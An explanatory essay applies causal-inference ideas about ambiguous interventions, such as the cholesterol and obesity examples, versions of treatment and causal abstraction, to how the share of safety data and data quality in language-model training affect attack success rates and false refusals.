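# Ambiguous manipulations of coarse training variables such as data quality and the amount of safety data

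## Training data choices as causal interventions

Developers of language models tend to describe their training data with summary quantities, such as the share of examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, or the quality of the web text. Two training sets can have the same value for such a quantity and differ in almost every example. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines call a change to a variable ambiguous when the variable's new value doesn't determine the underlying details that produce its effects. Their examples come from medicine, and applying the idea to training data goes beyond what they wrote.

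The effect of adding 1% safety data depends on what the data contains. Suppose two teams start from the same model, and each trains it further on 100,000 examples. Both truthfully report that 1,000 of these, or 1%, are safety data. The first team collects blunt requests for dangerous instructions and answers every one with the same one-line refusal. The second team collects requests that hide the dangerous part inside a story or role-play, and writes a reasoned answer to each that declines the harmful part and helps with the rest. The first model then refuses blunt requests but complies with disguised ones, and it also refuses a programmer who asks how to kill a process on a computer. The second model resists the disguised requests and helps the programmer.

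The teams are invented, but real teams can face the same difficulty. Neither team made a mistake, and repeating either experiment would not settle the question, because it has no answer until someone specifies which 1% is meant.

### The parts of a training run

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages, including pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text or other content over weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of information. In fine-tuning, they train the resulting base model further on a dataset chosen for a purpose. The experiments below most often use supervised fine-tuning, where each example pairs a request with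 a response and the model learns to imitate the response.

Safety data are training examples meant to teach a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. In the set-up that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes, the safety part of the fine-tuning set pairs toxic prompts with safe refusals, and the general part holds ordinary requests and responses. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, adds a third kind of example, which shows the model helping with benign requests so that it does not learn to refuse blindly. Whether to count these examples as safety data is a matter of convention, so two developers could report different shares of safety data for the same dataset.

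A quality filter is a program, used mostly on pretraining data, that scores documents and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Developers often start by giving it a small set of documents to treat as good. They also filter data to remove harmful content and duplicates or to balance topics, so readers learn little from the statement that a team "filtered" its data.

Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Runs that differ only in their seed show how much a result varies by chance. If swapping one set of safety examples for another changes a score no more than changing the seed does, the experiment gives no evidence that the choice of examples mattered.

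### Outcome measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, so lower is safer. It depends on which requests are tested and on the judge that decides what counts as complying. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open pretraining dataset, uses three lists of requests and two classifier programs as judges, one of them for only one list. *DataRx* (2026), on keeping models safe while fine-tuning them for a task, averages the rate over three test sets, so the average can stay the same while a model improves on one set and worsens on another. In the invented case, a test of blunt requests might show no difference between the two teams' models, while a test of disguised requests would show one clearly.

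A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Researchers therefore also measure false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, often ones worded like harmful requests (many papers call this over-refusal). *DataRx* measures them with XSTest, a standard set of test prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates plain harmless prompts from harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safety training, because a model may answer an ordinary question about cooking but refuse the same question inside an elaborate role-play.

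Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a standard test, such as MMLU (undergraduate-level subjects) or GPQA (graduate-level science). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such scores can mislead when the training data included the test questions. This is a particular risk when comparing data filters, because one filter may let through more of the test questions than another.

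### Setting a variable and observing it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to illustrate the difference between setting a variable and observing it. Low atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also causes the storm, so anyone who observes the needle can predict the weather, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it.

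Observational comparisons can also mislead when the variable is training data. Someone might collect a hundred published models and find that those trained on more safety data comply with fewer harmful requests. But developers who care more about safety may add more safety data and also test longer and patch more, and the extra testing could explain the whole pattern. To intervene, a researcher would take one training recipe, change only the share of safety data and train again.

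Leaving the rest alone is a demanding condition. Philosophers call a change surgical if it affects the outcome only through the variable in question. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a placebo effect, in which patients given a drug that does nothing recover because the act of treating them helped. A team that adds safety examples and switches to a newer base model in the same week has a similar problem, because the new base model could also affect the outcome.

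A causal graph shows variables as points, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) draws one for a gas grill. Arrows run from the knob and the gas connection to the gas level, from the gas level and the igniter to the flame, and from the flame to how well the meat cooks. Another arrow runs to how well the meat cooks from whether there is meat on the grill. An arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second while all the others are held fixed at some setting. Suppose someone sets the flame from outside, by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. This removes the arrows into the flame from the graph. The arrow from the flame to the meat stays, so the new flame affects how well the meat cooks, but the knob's position doesn't change.

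For a training run, the causal graph has arrows from the examples, their order, the seed and the program's settings to the trained model, and from the trained model to each outcome score. The share of safety data is harder to place because it is computed from the examples and has no effect on the model beyond theirs. A team that wants to change the share must choose which examples to change.

### Coarse variables and their realizations

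Body-mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, raises the same difficulty in medicine. One person can reach an index of 20 through months of exercise and another through liposuction. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* reports an argument by the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman that these routes may affect mortality differently. If so, "the effect of lowering body-mass index to 20" is too vague to have a value. In an observational study, researchers also don't know which route each person took.

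A coarse variable, such as body-mass index, summarises many details in one value. A realization is one concrete way of setting that value, such as reaching a body-mass index of 20 through exercise. For the two teams, the share of safety data is the coarse variable, and each team's 1,000 examples are a realization of "1%". "High-quality web text" is also coarse, and the documents that a particular filter kept are one realization of it.

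Differences between realizations do not always matter. Kerosene and gas at the same flame level would leave the meat equally well done, according to the rule in the grill example, but it would taste different. Whether a coarse description is good enough depends on the outcome of interest. A training variable that predicts the attack success rate well may predict false refusals badly.

Standard accounts of causation mostly ignore this ambiguity. Spirtes and Scheines point out that researchers define interventions slightly differently, but all assume that when someone ideally sets exactly one variable, it makes no difference how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most natural reading of "if this variable were set to this value, that outcome would follow" requires the outcome to follow under every intervention that sets the variable to that value, at least within the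 circumstances the causal model is supposed to cover. On that reading, "1% safety data makes a model resist disguised requests" is false if the first team's 1% does not have that effect, even though it fairly describes the second team's result.

Some epidemiologists think this standard is too strict. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that under it nobody could count obesity, high cholesterol or high blood pressure as a cause of anything, although epidemiology has a successful history of treating such states as causes. The objection has some force for training data too. A developer who knows only that adding refusals tends to reduce harmful compliance should not discard that knowledge because nobody has specified every example. But it is useful only to the extent that the ways people actually add refusals change harmful compliance in the same direction and by similar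 amounts. Whether setting a training variable to a given value amounts to one intervention with one effect is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may well differ from one variable to the next.

### Who needs the answer

Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, writes that a key question for scientists and decision makers is whether a given number "can be interpreted as a causal effect". In model training, this question matters most immediately to whoever has to choose a recipe. During the development of *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, the developers raised the number of harmful prompts from which they built refusals from 50 to 465 but kept the number of general examples the same, and the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Another team could follow the advice to add refusals but also add general data, which would be a different intervention under the same name.

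The problem appears in published ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a training recipe and keep the rest. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* varies the fraction of general data between 10% and 60%. *MixtureVitae* compares models that differ only in their pretraining dataset, with the same training procedure and a budget of 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). One comparison in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* keeps the harmful prompts and their order the same, and adds an equal number of harmless prompts. These are careful designs, but a percentage does not identify the examples used, as a named dataset does. Rules of thumb are also stated as percentages. For example, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work for the claim that about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to make a model answer most toxic prompts safely.

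An ablation's result would not reveal a problem either. Spirtes and Scheines observe that nothing in a randomized trial on total cholesterol would show that its result depended on how the doctors had changed the cholesterol. If researchers repeat an ablation with ten seeds and get almost identical scores, they have good evidence that the result was not luck. But if all ten runs used the same 1,000 safety examples, the scores are no evidence of what a different 1,000 would do.

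The last group wants to apply a result to another model. *DataRx* varies the share of safety data on three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. When each model is trained on the same examples, differences in outcome beyond seed noise can be attributed to the models. A developer who reads that 2% safety data worked on Llama and then assembles a new 2% for their own model has changed both the model and the specific examples. If the result disappoints, they can't tell which change was responsible.

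## One variable value, several possible interventions

Spirtes and Scheines illustrate their argument with an invented population. Each person has two kinds of cholesterol, HDL and LDL, each either low or high. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, and the two levels are statistically independent. High LDL tends to cause heart disease, while high HDL tends to prevent it. Total cholesterol is low when both are low, medium when exactly one is high, and high when both are high.

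| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of the population | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 |

The population shares follow from the 20% and the 40% by multiplication. For example, 80% of people have low HDL and 40% have high LDL, so 32% have both.

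Suppose a doctor wants to bring a patient's total cholesterol to medium. One treatment does this by leaving the patient with low HDL and high LDL, and the probability of heart disease is then 0.8. Another does it by leaving the patient with high HDL and low LDL, and the probability is then 0.1. The rate across the whole population is 0.484. Setting total cholesterol to medium can therefore make heart disease much more or much less likely than average, and the doctor can't predict which without knowing the resulting HDL and LDL levels.

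### Observing medium cholesterol

Someone who gives no treatment and only looks at people with medium cholesterol gets a third number:

P(heart disease | medium) = (0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1) / (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.268 / 0.44 ≈ 0.61

The forecast of 0.61 is right for a stranger if the doctor knows only that their total cholesterol is medium, but it doesn't predict the result of either treatment. It is the average of 0.8 and 0.1, weighted by the proportions of people with medium cholesterol in this population who have high LDL (about 73%) and high HDL (about 27%). There is no reason to expect a drug to reproduce these proportions.

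One response is to be stricter about what counts as an intervention on total cholesterol. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines a rule under which an action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone only if it leaves the relation between total cholesterol and heart disease unchanged. With the numbers above, an action that gives everyone medium cholesterol would count only if it left heart disease at 0.61, for instance by raising LDL in 73% of people and HDL in the rest. The question about medium cholesterol then has a single answer, but the two treatments a doctor can prescribe no longer count as interventions on total cholesterol.

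The ambiguity arises because the summary variable discards information. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes contrasts total cholesterol with a change of units. We can convert a height in feet back into inches, so the choice of unit makes no difference to causal reasoning, but we can't recover HDL and LDL from their total. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) includes another component, VLDL, and treats the total as tied to its parts by a constraint, just as a Fahrenheit temperature is tied to the Celsius one. A doctor can't change the total without changing at least one part, and a target for the total doesn't specify which parts should change.

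Researchers seem to have run into this problem with cholesterol. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount that early experiments assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol, and that some found higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease while others found the opposite. They attribute the conflicting results to some diets raising LDL and others raising HDL.

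### Four answers to the doctor's question

Spirtes and Scheines list four possible answers that someone could give about the effect if they know the table but not which treatment the doctor will use. The most informative is the whole range of effects, which here means that the probability will be either 0.1 or 0.8.

Another is the Bayesian approach of assigning a probability to each way of reaching medium cholesterol and averaging over them. If p is the probability that the treatment leaves LDL high and HDL low, the expected probability of heart disease is 0.1 + 0.7p. At p = 0.5 this is 0.45, slightly below the population rate of 0.484. At p = 0.6 it is 0.52, slightly above. Two people who disagree a little about what doctors usually prescribe could therefore disagree about whether medium cholesterol is good for the heart.

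One can also answer "can't tell", which is accurate but ignores the information in the table. Or one can give a single number, such as 0.1, without mentioning that another treatment would give a different one. A randomized trial produces this last answer, which Spirtes and Scheines call misleading.

To see why, imagine a company whose drug raises HDL and lowers LDL. It randomly assigns half of a large group of volunteers to the drug and half to a placebo. Everyone who takes the drug ends up with medium cholesterol, and 10% of them develop heart disease, against about 48% of the placebo group. Randomization made the two groups alike before the trial, so the drug did cause the difference. Repeating the trial with the same drug gives the same result, and the company announces that medium cholesterol protects the heart. A competitor whose drug raises LDL and lowers HDL runs an equally careful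 trial and finds that 80% of the people who take it develop heart disease. Both companies correctly measured the effect of their own drug, but not "the effect of medium cholesterol". *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) describes the general problem, which is that what the researchers randomly assigned may not be precisely the treatment.

The companies in this story at least know what their drugs do to HDL and LDL, which Spirtes thinks is unusual. He writes that people who pass a law or give a therapy often assume they are manipulating one particular variable, but typically don't know beforehand whether they are.

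### Effects that are determinate for some outcomes

A coarse variable can still have a single effect. In their second example, Spirtes and Scheines keep the same population and change only the probabilities of heart disease, to 0.1 for low total cholesterol, 0.3 for medium and 0.8 for high. The probability for medium is now 0.3 whether LDL or HDL is the high one. They call an effect determinate when, as here, every way of giving the variable its value leads to the same result for the outcome. Observation then also reliably predicts the effect of treatment, because 30% of the people who already have medium cholesterol develop heart disease, and so do 30% of the people whose cholesterol a doctor brings to medium by either treatment.

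The population also suffers from two other diseases. Disease 1 depends on HDL alone, with a probability of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Disease 2 depends on LDL alone, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. For a patient with medium total cholesterol, the second example gives:

| How total cholesterol came to be medium | Heart disease | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low HDL, high LDL | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
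| high HDL, low LDL | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Researchers who tried both treatments and measured only heart disease would find no difference and might conclude that the choice of treatment doesn't matter. They would miss that one treatment makes Disease 1 more than four times as likely as the other does. Total cholesterol is therefore ambiguous for the two other diseases but not for heart disease.

The same example shows how assuming that interventions are unambiguous can mislead people who have only observational data. Disease 1 and Disease 2 are unrelated to each other, but each is correlated with total cholesterol. Under standard methods for inferring causes from data, this pattern is evidence that changing total cholesterol would affect neither disease. Spirtes and Scheines report the inferred effect on Disease 1 as "none" if manipulations are assumed to be unambiguous, and "can't tell" if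 they may be ambiguous. "None" is wrong, since a doctor who brings a patient to medium cholesterol by raising HDL raises the probability of Disease 1 to 0.9.

Determinate effects are also fragile. The effect on heart disease is determinate only because two separate probabilities both happen to equal 0.3. Causal search methods usually assume that such exact coincidences don't occur (an assumption called faithfulness), and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax this assumption to allow for determinate effects. In practice near-equality may be enough, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) develops the theory in that direction.

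### Versions of a treatment

Statisticians write Y_j(a) for the outcome that individual j would have if given treatment a. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, explain that this notation depends on two assumptions, which Donald Rubin named the "stable unit treatment value assumption". One is that j's outcome doesn't depend on which treatments other people receive. The other is that treatment a doesn't come in several versions with different outcomes.

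Their main example is surgery, which three surgeons of unequal skill might perform. They add a second symbol, k, for the version, so that a patient has three potential outcomes under surgery instead of one. The surgeon makes no difference if

Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k′) for every individual j and all versions k and k′ of treatment a.

This condition is called treatment-variation irrelevance. VanderWeele and Hernan note that it can hold for one outcome and fail for another. Spirtes and Scheines make the same point about determinate effects. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) gives an example from radiotherapy. Hospitals vary in how they divide the dose over sessions, but according to the paper it is reasonable to assume that this would not change how much trouble patients have swallowing six months later. But an older and a newer machine might deliver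 the planned dose with different accuracy, and if that affected the outcome, researchers would be comparing "different treatments under the same label".

Treatment-variation irrelevance is easy to confuse with consistency, a related assumption that links potential outcomes to data. With versions in the notation, consistency says that a patient who received treatment a in version k has the observed outcome Y_j(a, k). A patient of the second surgeon gets the result that the second surgeon would produce. This can be true even if the third surgeon would have done much better. (There is a debate about whether consistency is an assumption at all or a theorem, for which *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) points to Pearl.)

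An obvious fix is to treat each version as a separate treatment and ask about surgery by the second surgeon. But VanderWeele and Hernan point out that hospital records may not show who operated, and that patients who can't choose their surgeon want to know about surgery as they will actually receive it, which is an average over surgeons. They add that no health service could give every operation to its best surgeon. Model developers are better placed in one respect, because they can keep an exact copy of the training data, which outsiders usually don't have.

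### Coarse models of detailed systems

Computer scientists came to the same condition from another direction, by asking when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one. Rubenstein and colleagues answer with what they call an exact transformation. A function τ (the Greek letter tau) converts each detailed state into a coarse one, as adding HDL and LDL gives total cholesterol. A second function, ω (omega), converts each allowed intervention on the details into an intervention in the coarse model. There are then two routes from a detailed intervention i to a prediction about the coarse variables. One can carry out i in the detailed model and summarise the result with τ. Or one can convert the intervention first and carry out ω(i) in the coarse model. The transformation is exact if both routes give the same probabilities for every allowed intervention:

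τ(P_detailed after i) = P_coarse after ω(i).

Total cholesterol fails this test in the first example. The coarse model represents both of the doctor's treatments as "set total cholesterol to medium", and it can have only one probability of heart disease for that intervention. In the detailed model, the probability is 0.8 for one treatment and 0.1 for the other, so the coarse model's probability must differ from at least one of these.

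Some summaries do pass. Rubenstein and colleagues give a linear example, which Beckers and Halpern (2018) restate in *Abstracting Causal Models*. Several causes X_1, X_2 and so on affect several outcomes, and the coarse model contains only the average cause and the average outcome. This works if every cause has the same total effect a, summed over all the outcomes. The sum of the outcomes is then a times the sum of the causes, plus noise, so it doesn't matter which cause increased. If the total effects were 1 for X_1 and 3 for X_2, the settings (2, 0) and (0, 2) would have the same average but produce outcome sums of 2 and 6. By analogy, the number of safety examples would be a good summary if every example lowered the attack success rate by the same amount.

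Beckers and Halpern think the definition of exact transformations is too permissive. A convenient choice of probabilities can hide a real difference between two models, and so can a convenient choice of ω, because the modeller chooses it separately from τ. In their stricter notion of abstraction, τ determines which coarse intervention corresponds to each detailed one. They also warn against replacing three variables with their sum when two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes, as happens with total cholesterol.

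Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the requirement behind these definitions the abstract invariance condition. Two detailed values may share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects, as far as the coarse model can register them. In simplified notation, let v and v′ be two detailed states, u the background factors that the model doesn't explain, and f the mechanism that produces the next variables. The condition is:

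if τ(v) = τ(v′), then τ(f(v, u)) = τ(f(v′, u)) for every u.

In their example, a data scientist sorts three insurance plans into "cheap" and "expensive". One of the two cheap plans has a 0.9 probability of paying a claim and the other 0.1, so "the effect of buying a cheap plan" has no single value. They add that researchers generally assume the condition whenever they use a coarse description but can seldom verify it, because the detailed model is rarely available. A summary violates the condition if it omits something that affects downstream variables.

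In some systems, the direction of causation between coarse variables, and not only the size of the effect, can depend on which actions are available. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example with four variables, where X_1 causes Y_1 and Y_2 causes X_2, and the coarse variables are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. People who can act only on X_1 and Y_1 will find that the X average influences the Y average and not the reverse, while people who can act only on X_2 and Y_2 will find the opposite.

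### The same symbols for a training run

A few researchers already describe training choices as causal interventions. In *Is More Data All You Need?*, Vlontzos, Reynaud and Kainz (2022) intervene on the size and composition of a dataset while keeping the model's architecture and settings fixed. They ask whether a wrongly classified sample would have been classified correctly if the model had been trained on a different dataset. They describe these as interventions on the dataset's overall statistics, which are coarse variables.

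The nearest work to the question here is König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. They call everything controllable about training the recipe, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds, and they treat a change to it as a treatment. The effect of treatment a on an outcome y is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it:

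effect of a = E[y(a)] − E[y(no change)], for a given recipe.

One of their examples is adding mathematical data to see how it affects scores on reasoning tests. The outcome y(a) is well defined if a is a particular file of mathematics problems. If a is only "add mathematical data", we also need VanderWeele and Hernan's second symbol, k, to identify the file, because y(a, k) may vary with k. Combining the two notations gives the following dictionary, which extends both works to safety data.

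| Cholesterol | Versions of treatment | Causal abstraction | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium total cholesterol | a | τ(v) | 1% safety data |
| the levels of HDL and LDL | k | v | the particular 1,000 examples |
| the patient | j | u | base model, other data, settings and seed |
| how the body responds | Y_j as a function of a and k | f | training, then testing |
| heart disease | the value of Y_j(a, k) | τ(f(v, u)) | attack success rate |

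HDL and LDL correspond to different kinds of safety example, such as the two invented teams' bare refusals and reasoned answers. A total of 1,000 examples could be all bare refusals, all reasoned answers, or any mixture, and each mixture could be made up of many different texts. If Disease 1 stands for false refusals, the second cholesterol example describes a coarse variable whose realizations all lower the attack success rate equally, but some make the model refuse far more harmless requests than others.

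### Where the three conditions differ

The conditions agree in the simple cases above, but they are not equivalent. Suppose a team trains a model with safety set A and another with safety set B, and does this for two seeds:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate with set A | 10% | 20% |
| Attack success rate with set B | 20% | 10% |

If these two seeds are representative, each set gives 10% half the time and 20% the other half. Determinacy in Spirtes and Scheines's sense holds because it compares probabilities. Treatment-variation irrelevance fails for both seeds because it compares outcomes for each individual, here each seed. The abstract invariance condition also fails because it must hold for every value of the background factors u. The table illustrates the weakness that Beckers and Halpern found in exact transformations, which is that matching probabilities can hide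 a difference in individual outcomes.

For training data, comparing probabilities seems the more useful standard. Replacing a single example changes the weight updates from that point on, so two realizations would almost never give identical scores seed by seed, even if nobody could say which was better. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* similarly suggests reading consistency between several studies as "an equality in distribution rather than in value".

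The conditions also differ in how many outcomes they cover. Determinacy and treatment-variation irrelevance apply to one outcome at a time, whereas the abstract invariance condition covers every variable in the coarse model. A model that contains the share of safety data and the attack success rate might therefore satisfy abstract invariance but violate it once someone adds false refusals as a variable. Xia and Bareinboim mention that one can avoid this problem by claiming only that a coarse model is correct for one specific causal question. A developer who cares about a single benchmark could likewise limit the claim to that benchmark.

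The difference that matters most in practice is which realizations have to agree. Spirtes and Scheines consider every combination of HDL and LDL that gives the target total. VanderWeele and Hernan consider a set of versions that the analyst lists. Rubenstein and colleagues give each model a set of allowed interventions. Beckers and Halpern illustrate the effect of this restriction with an election in which 99 voters fall into three groups, and members of the same group react to campaign advertisements in the same way. Adding up the votes in each group is harmless if the only interventions are choices of which advertisements to show. If someone could also set voter 3's vote, it would be unclear what that intervention corresponds to in the coarse model.

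Allowing fewer interventions makes the condition easier to satisfy but less informative. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) observes that when few interventions are allowed, the equation has to hold for fewer distributions and the link between the detailed and the coarse model is weaker. If "1% safety data" may refer to any 1,000 examples that somebody could honestly label as safety data, the condition will almost certainly fail, because one such set is the same refusal repeated 1,000 times. The condition could well hold, at least approximately, if the phrase may refer only to 1,000 examples drawn at random from one named dataset of 100,000. But the result then applies only to that dataset and sampling method, which is a narrower claim than most people would take "1% safety data" to mean.

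A model's predictions usually don't depend on how an intervention is carried out, which *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) calls "problematic and unrealistic". The paper requires whoever builds a coarse model to state how each coarse intervention changes the details. For total cholesterol, this could be a list of permitted diets that have comparable effects on HDL and LDL. For training data, the counterpart is a selection rule, which is a team's stated procedure for picking examples.

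### Ambiguity, confounding and noise

Two teams can get different results from "the same" change to their training data for several reasons other than ambiguity. Ambiguity is a difference between Y_j(a, k) and Y_j(a, k′), where the recipe and the coarse value stay the same and only the realization changes. König and colleagues sort the threats to training research into four types of validity, and most of the other reasons fit under one of them.

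Confounding comes from how recipes got their values of a. König and colleagues give the example of calendar time. Developers have tuned the training data of newer model families more closely to the benchmarks, so the fact that these families need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score doesn't show that their architectures are better. Changing a single part of one recipe removes this confounding but leaves the ambiguity, just as randomization did in the two drug trials.

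In observational data, however, ambiguity can create confounding. VanderWeele and Hernan describe a health plan that affects survival only by influencing whether patients have surgery and which surgeon operates. If surgeons were interchangeable, researchers comparing patients who did and didn't have surgery could ignore the plan. Because surgeons differ, they must account for it. In a similar insurance example from Xia and Bareinboim, one company mostly sells the good cheap plan and its rival mostly sells the bad one. Claims on cheap plans therefore succeed 74% of the time at the first company and 26% at the rival, although the company affects claims only through the plans it sells. Likewise, safety-minded developers who add more safety data may also write better examples, and a comparison of published models would then attribute some of the effect of quality to the amount of data.

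More runs reduce seed noise, which is a matter of statistical validity, but they don't reduce ambiguity. If the attack success rate averages 12% over many seeds with set A and 30% with set B, additional runs make both averages more precise but don't bring them closer together.

Measurement error changes the recorded outcome but not the trained model. For example, a program that classifies whether a model complied with a harmful request might mislabel a long, reasoned refusal as compliance. A model trained on reasoned answers would then look less safe than one trained on one-line refusals, even if both withheld the same information. The team can check for this without new training by having people grade the saved responses. If the difference disappears under better grading, it came from the program's errors and not from the models' behaviour.

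Differences between base models raise the question of external validity, which is whether an effect found with one recipe also holds for another. The comparison is between Y_j(a, k) and Y_i(a, k), where the examples are the same but the models i and j differ. The choice of examples and the choice of model can also interact. Set A might work better than set B on a small model but worse on a large one, for instance if only the large model can learn from long explanations. Detecting this requires testing both sets on both models.

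The remaining type in König and colleagues' scheme, construct validity, is the closest to ambiguity. It concerns whether the treatment and outcome in an experiment match the ones in the research question. They discuss studies of whether models leak private text from their training data. Pretraining a model again for each test would cost too much, so researchers often fine-tune a finished model on the private text, going over it many times. "Trained on private data" accurately describes both procedures. But more passes over a text make leakage more likely, and models typically forget examples they saw only once, early in pretraining, so fine-tuning tends to overestimate the danger. König and colleagues can call this an error because the research question was about pretraining, and fine-tuning was a substitute for it. But when someone asks about the effect of 1% safety data, they usually have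 no particular 1,000 examples in mind, so there is no intended treatment that an experiment could fail to match.

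## Settings the training program reads and summaries of the data

Training is a computation, and one can write it as a function:

model = A(examples, order, seed, settings).

Here A is the training program. The examples are the exact texts, the order is the sequence in which A processes them, the seed fixes any other random choices, and the settings cover everything else, including the model's starting weights. Together these four make up a full training specification. Running A twice on the same specification gives the same model, apart from hardware noise, which arises because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently.

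The program repeats one step many times. It takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them and adjusts every weight a little. In the simplest version, the adjustment is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error with respect to that weight.

The share of safety data doesn't appear in this formula. A team computes it separately, by dividing the number of examples labelled as safety data by the total. Suppose a file of 100,000 examples contains 1,000 refusals and 1,000 helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful. If the team starts counting the helpful answers as safety data, the share rises from 1% to 2%, but the file and the model stay the same. Doubling the learning rate, by contrast, doubles the first adjustment and alters every later one.

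A share can become an input, however. Training programs often accept several files with a sampling weight for each. If the safety file has a weight of 0.01, the program draws each example from that file with probability 0.01, and 100,000 draws will usually include between 940 and 1,060 safety examples. Because the program reads this weight, changing it to 0.02 is one definite intervention, apart from the random seed, as long as the files stay the same. But the weight affects the model only through the texts in the file, so a second team that enters 0.01 for a different safety file carries out a different intervention.

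### Incomplete descriptions of settings

Developers can also describe the training program's actual inputs too vaguely. For example, the learning rate usually changes during training according to a schedule, but a paper might report only a peak learning rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 updates. The learning rates of all the updates add up to 0.1 if the rate stays at its peak, but to about 0.05 if it falls in a straight line to zero. A model trained with the falling rate therefore has roughly half as much opportunity to move away from its starting point.

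An epoch is one pass through the dataset. Three epochs over 10,000 examples is 1.5 million tokens if the examples average 50 tokens each, and 30 million if they average 1,000. A batch size of 8 could mean 8 examples per update, or 8 on each of 16 processors, which is 128 per update.

A peak learning rate is a coarse variable by the same definition as the share of safety data, because it summarises a whole schedule in one value. The difference is mostly practical, since a configuration file of a few dozen lines fully describes the settings, while fully describing "1% safety data" requires the 1,000 texts themselves or the rule that picked them.

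Researchers who study how income affects health have a similar problem, even though income sounds equally concrete. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* argues that the causal pathways involved depend on how "income" and "income change" are defined. Two unbiased studies of the same population that use different definitions can therefore find different effects of income.

### The dispute over obesity

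Adding a schedule or a token count makes a setting precise, but it doesn't settle whether a summary like the share of safety data can have an effect of its own. Epidemiologists and computer scientists have argued about this for years, mainly using obesity as the example.

Hernán and Taubman (2008) conclude in *Does obesity shorten life?* that observational studies can't estimate an unambiguous effect of obesity on mortality, because people can reach the same body-mass index in different ways. They add that this vagueness also undermines other conditions for causal inference, such as exchangeability, which requires that the compared groups would have fared alike under the same treatment. The same problem would arise when comparing published language models. A researcher who hasn't decided which way of adding safety data they mean can't say which other differences between the models to correct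 for.

*Paper 1*, a set of online reading notes on the article, describes the two options for an analyst who still wants a single number. The first is to assume that every intervention on body-mass index has the same effect on mortality, which, according to the notes, is unlikely to be true. The second is to imagine a complex intervention that gives obese people the same mix of diet, exercise and other determinants as people who aren't obese, which is unlikely to be feasible. The training counterpart of this intervention would be to add safety data in whatever mixture of styles the developers of existing models use.

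Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the argument. He defines do(X = x) as a hypothetical minimal intervention that sets the variable X to the value x and leaves everything else intact, especially the processes that respond to X. Diet and exercise are two practical ways to change obesity, and both have side effects. In Pearl's view, those side effects belong to diet and exercise, and the effect of obesity itself doesn't depend on them. To study a specific method, one can write do(diet = z) or define a new operator that specifies the means.

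His main parallel is gas pressure. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure P to volume V, amount of gas n and temperature T (R is a constant). Nobody can change the pressure without changing at least one of the other three, and changing any of these has side effects. Yet people readily talk about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. He also asks why doctors would measure blood pressure if, as Hernán and Taubman's criterion implies, it had no well-defined effect.

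Pearl also thinks effects of this kind are useful in practice. Laws today can restrict cigarette advertising but can't stop people smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer, because it is a stable biological fact that helps them assess many policies. If smoking had no effect on cancer, they could conclude without further trials that higher cigarette taxes wouldn't lower cancer rates.

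He does recognise that some actions lack a single effect. An instruction to "paint the wall red or blue" is only partly specified, so its effect is a range of values unless one adds further assumptions.

VanderWeele has written on versions of treatment, but his eAppendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework* (2018) takes a position closer to Pearl's than that work might suggest. He proposes that a hypothetical intervention simply specifies a state, possibly contrary to fact. It is well defined if each individual in the population would then have a unique outcome, or a unique distribution of outcomes. The definition includes an outcome, an exposure, a value and a population, so a claim that omits any of these is incomplete. Pearl thinks the proposal leaves a gap. VanderWeele had remarked that for a town's temperature to be different, the wind and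 air pressure might have to be different too. Pearl would hold those factors at their current state and change only the temperature.

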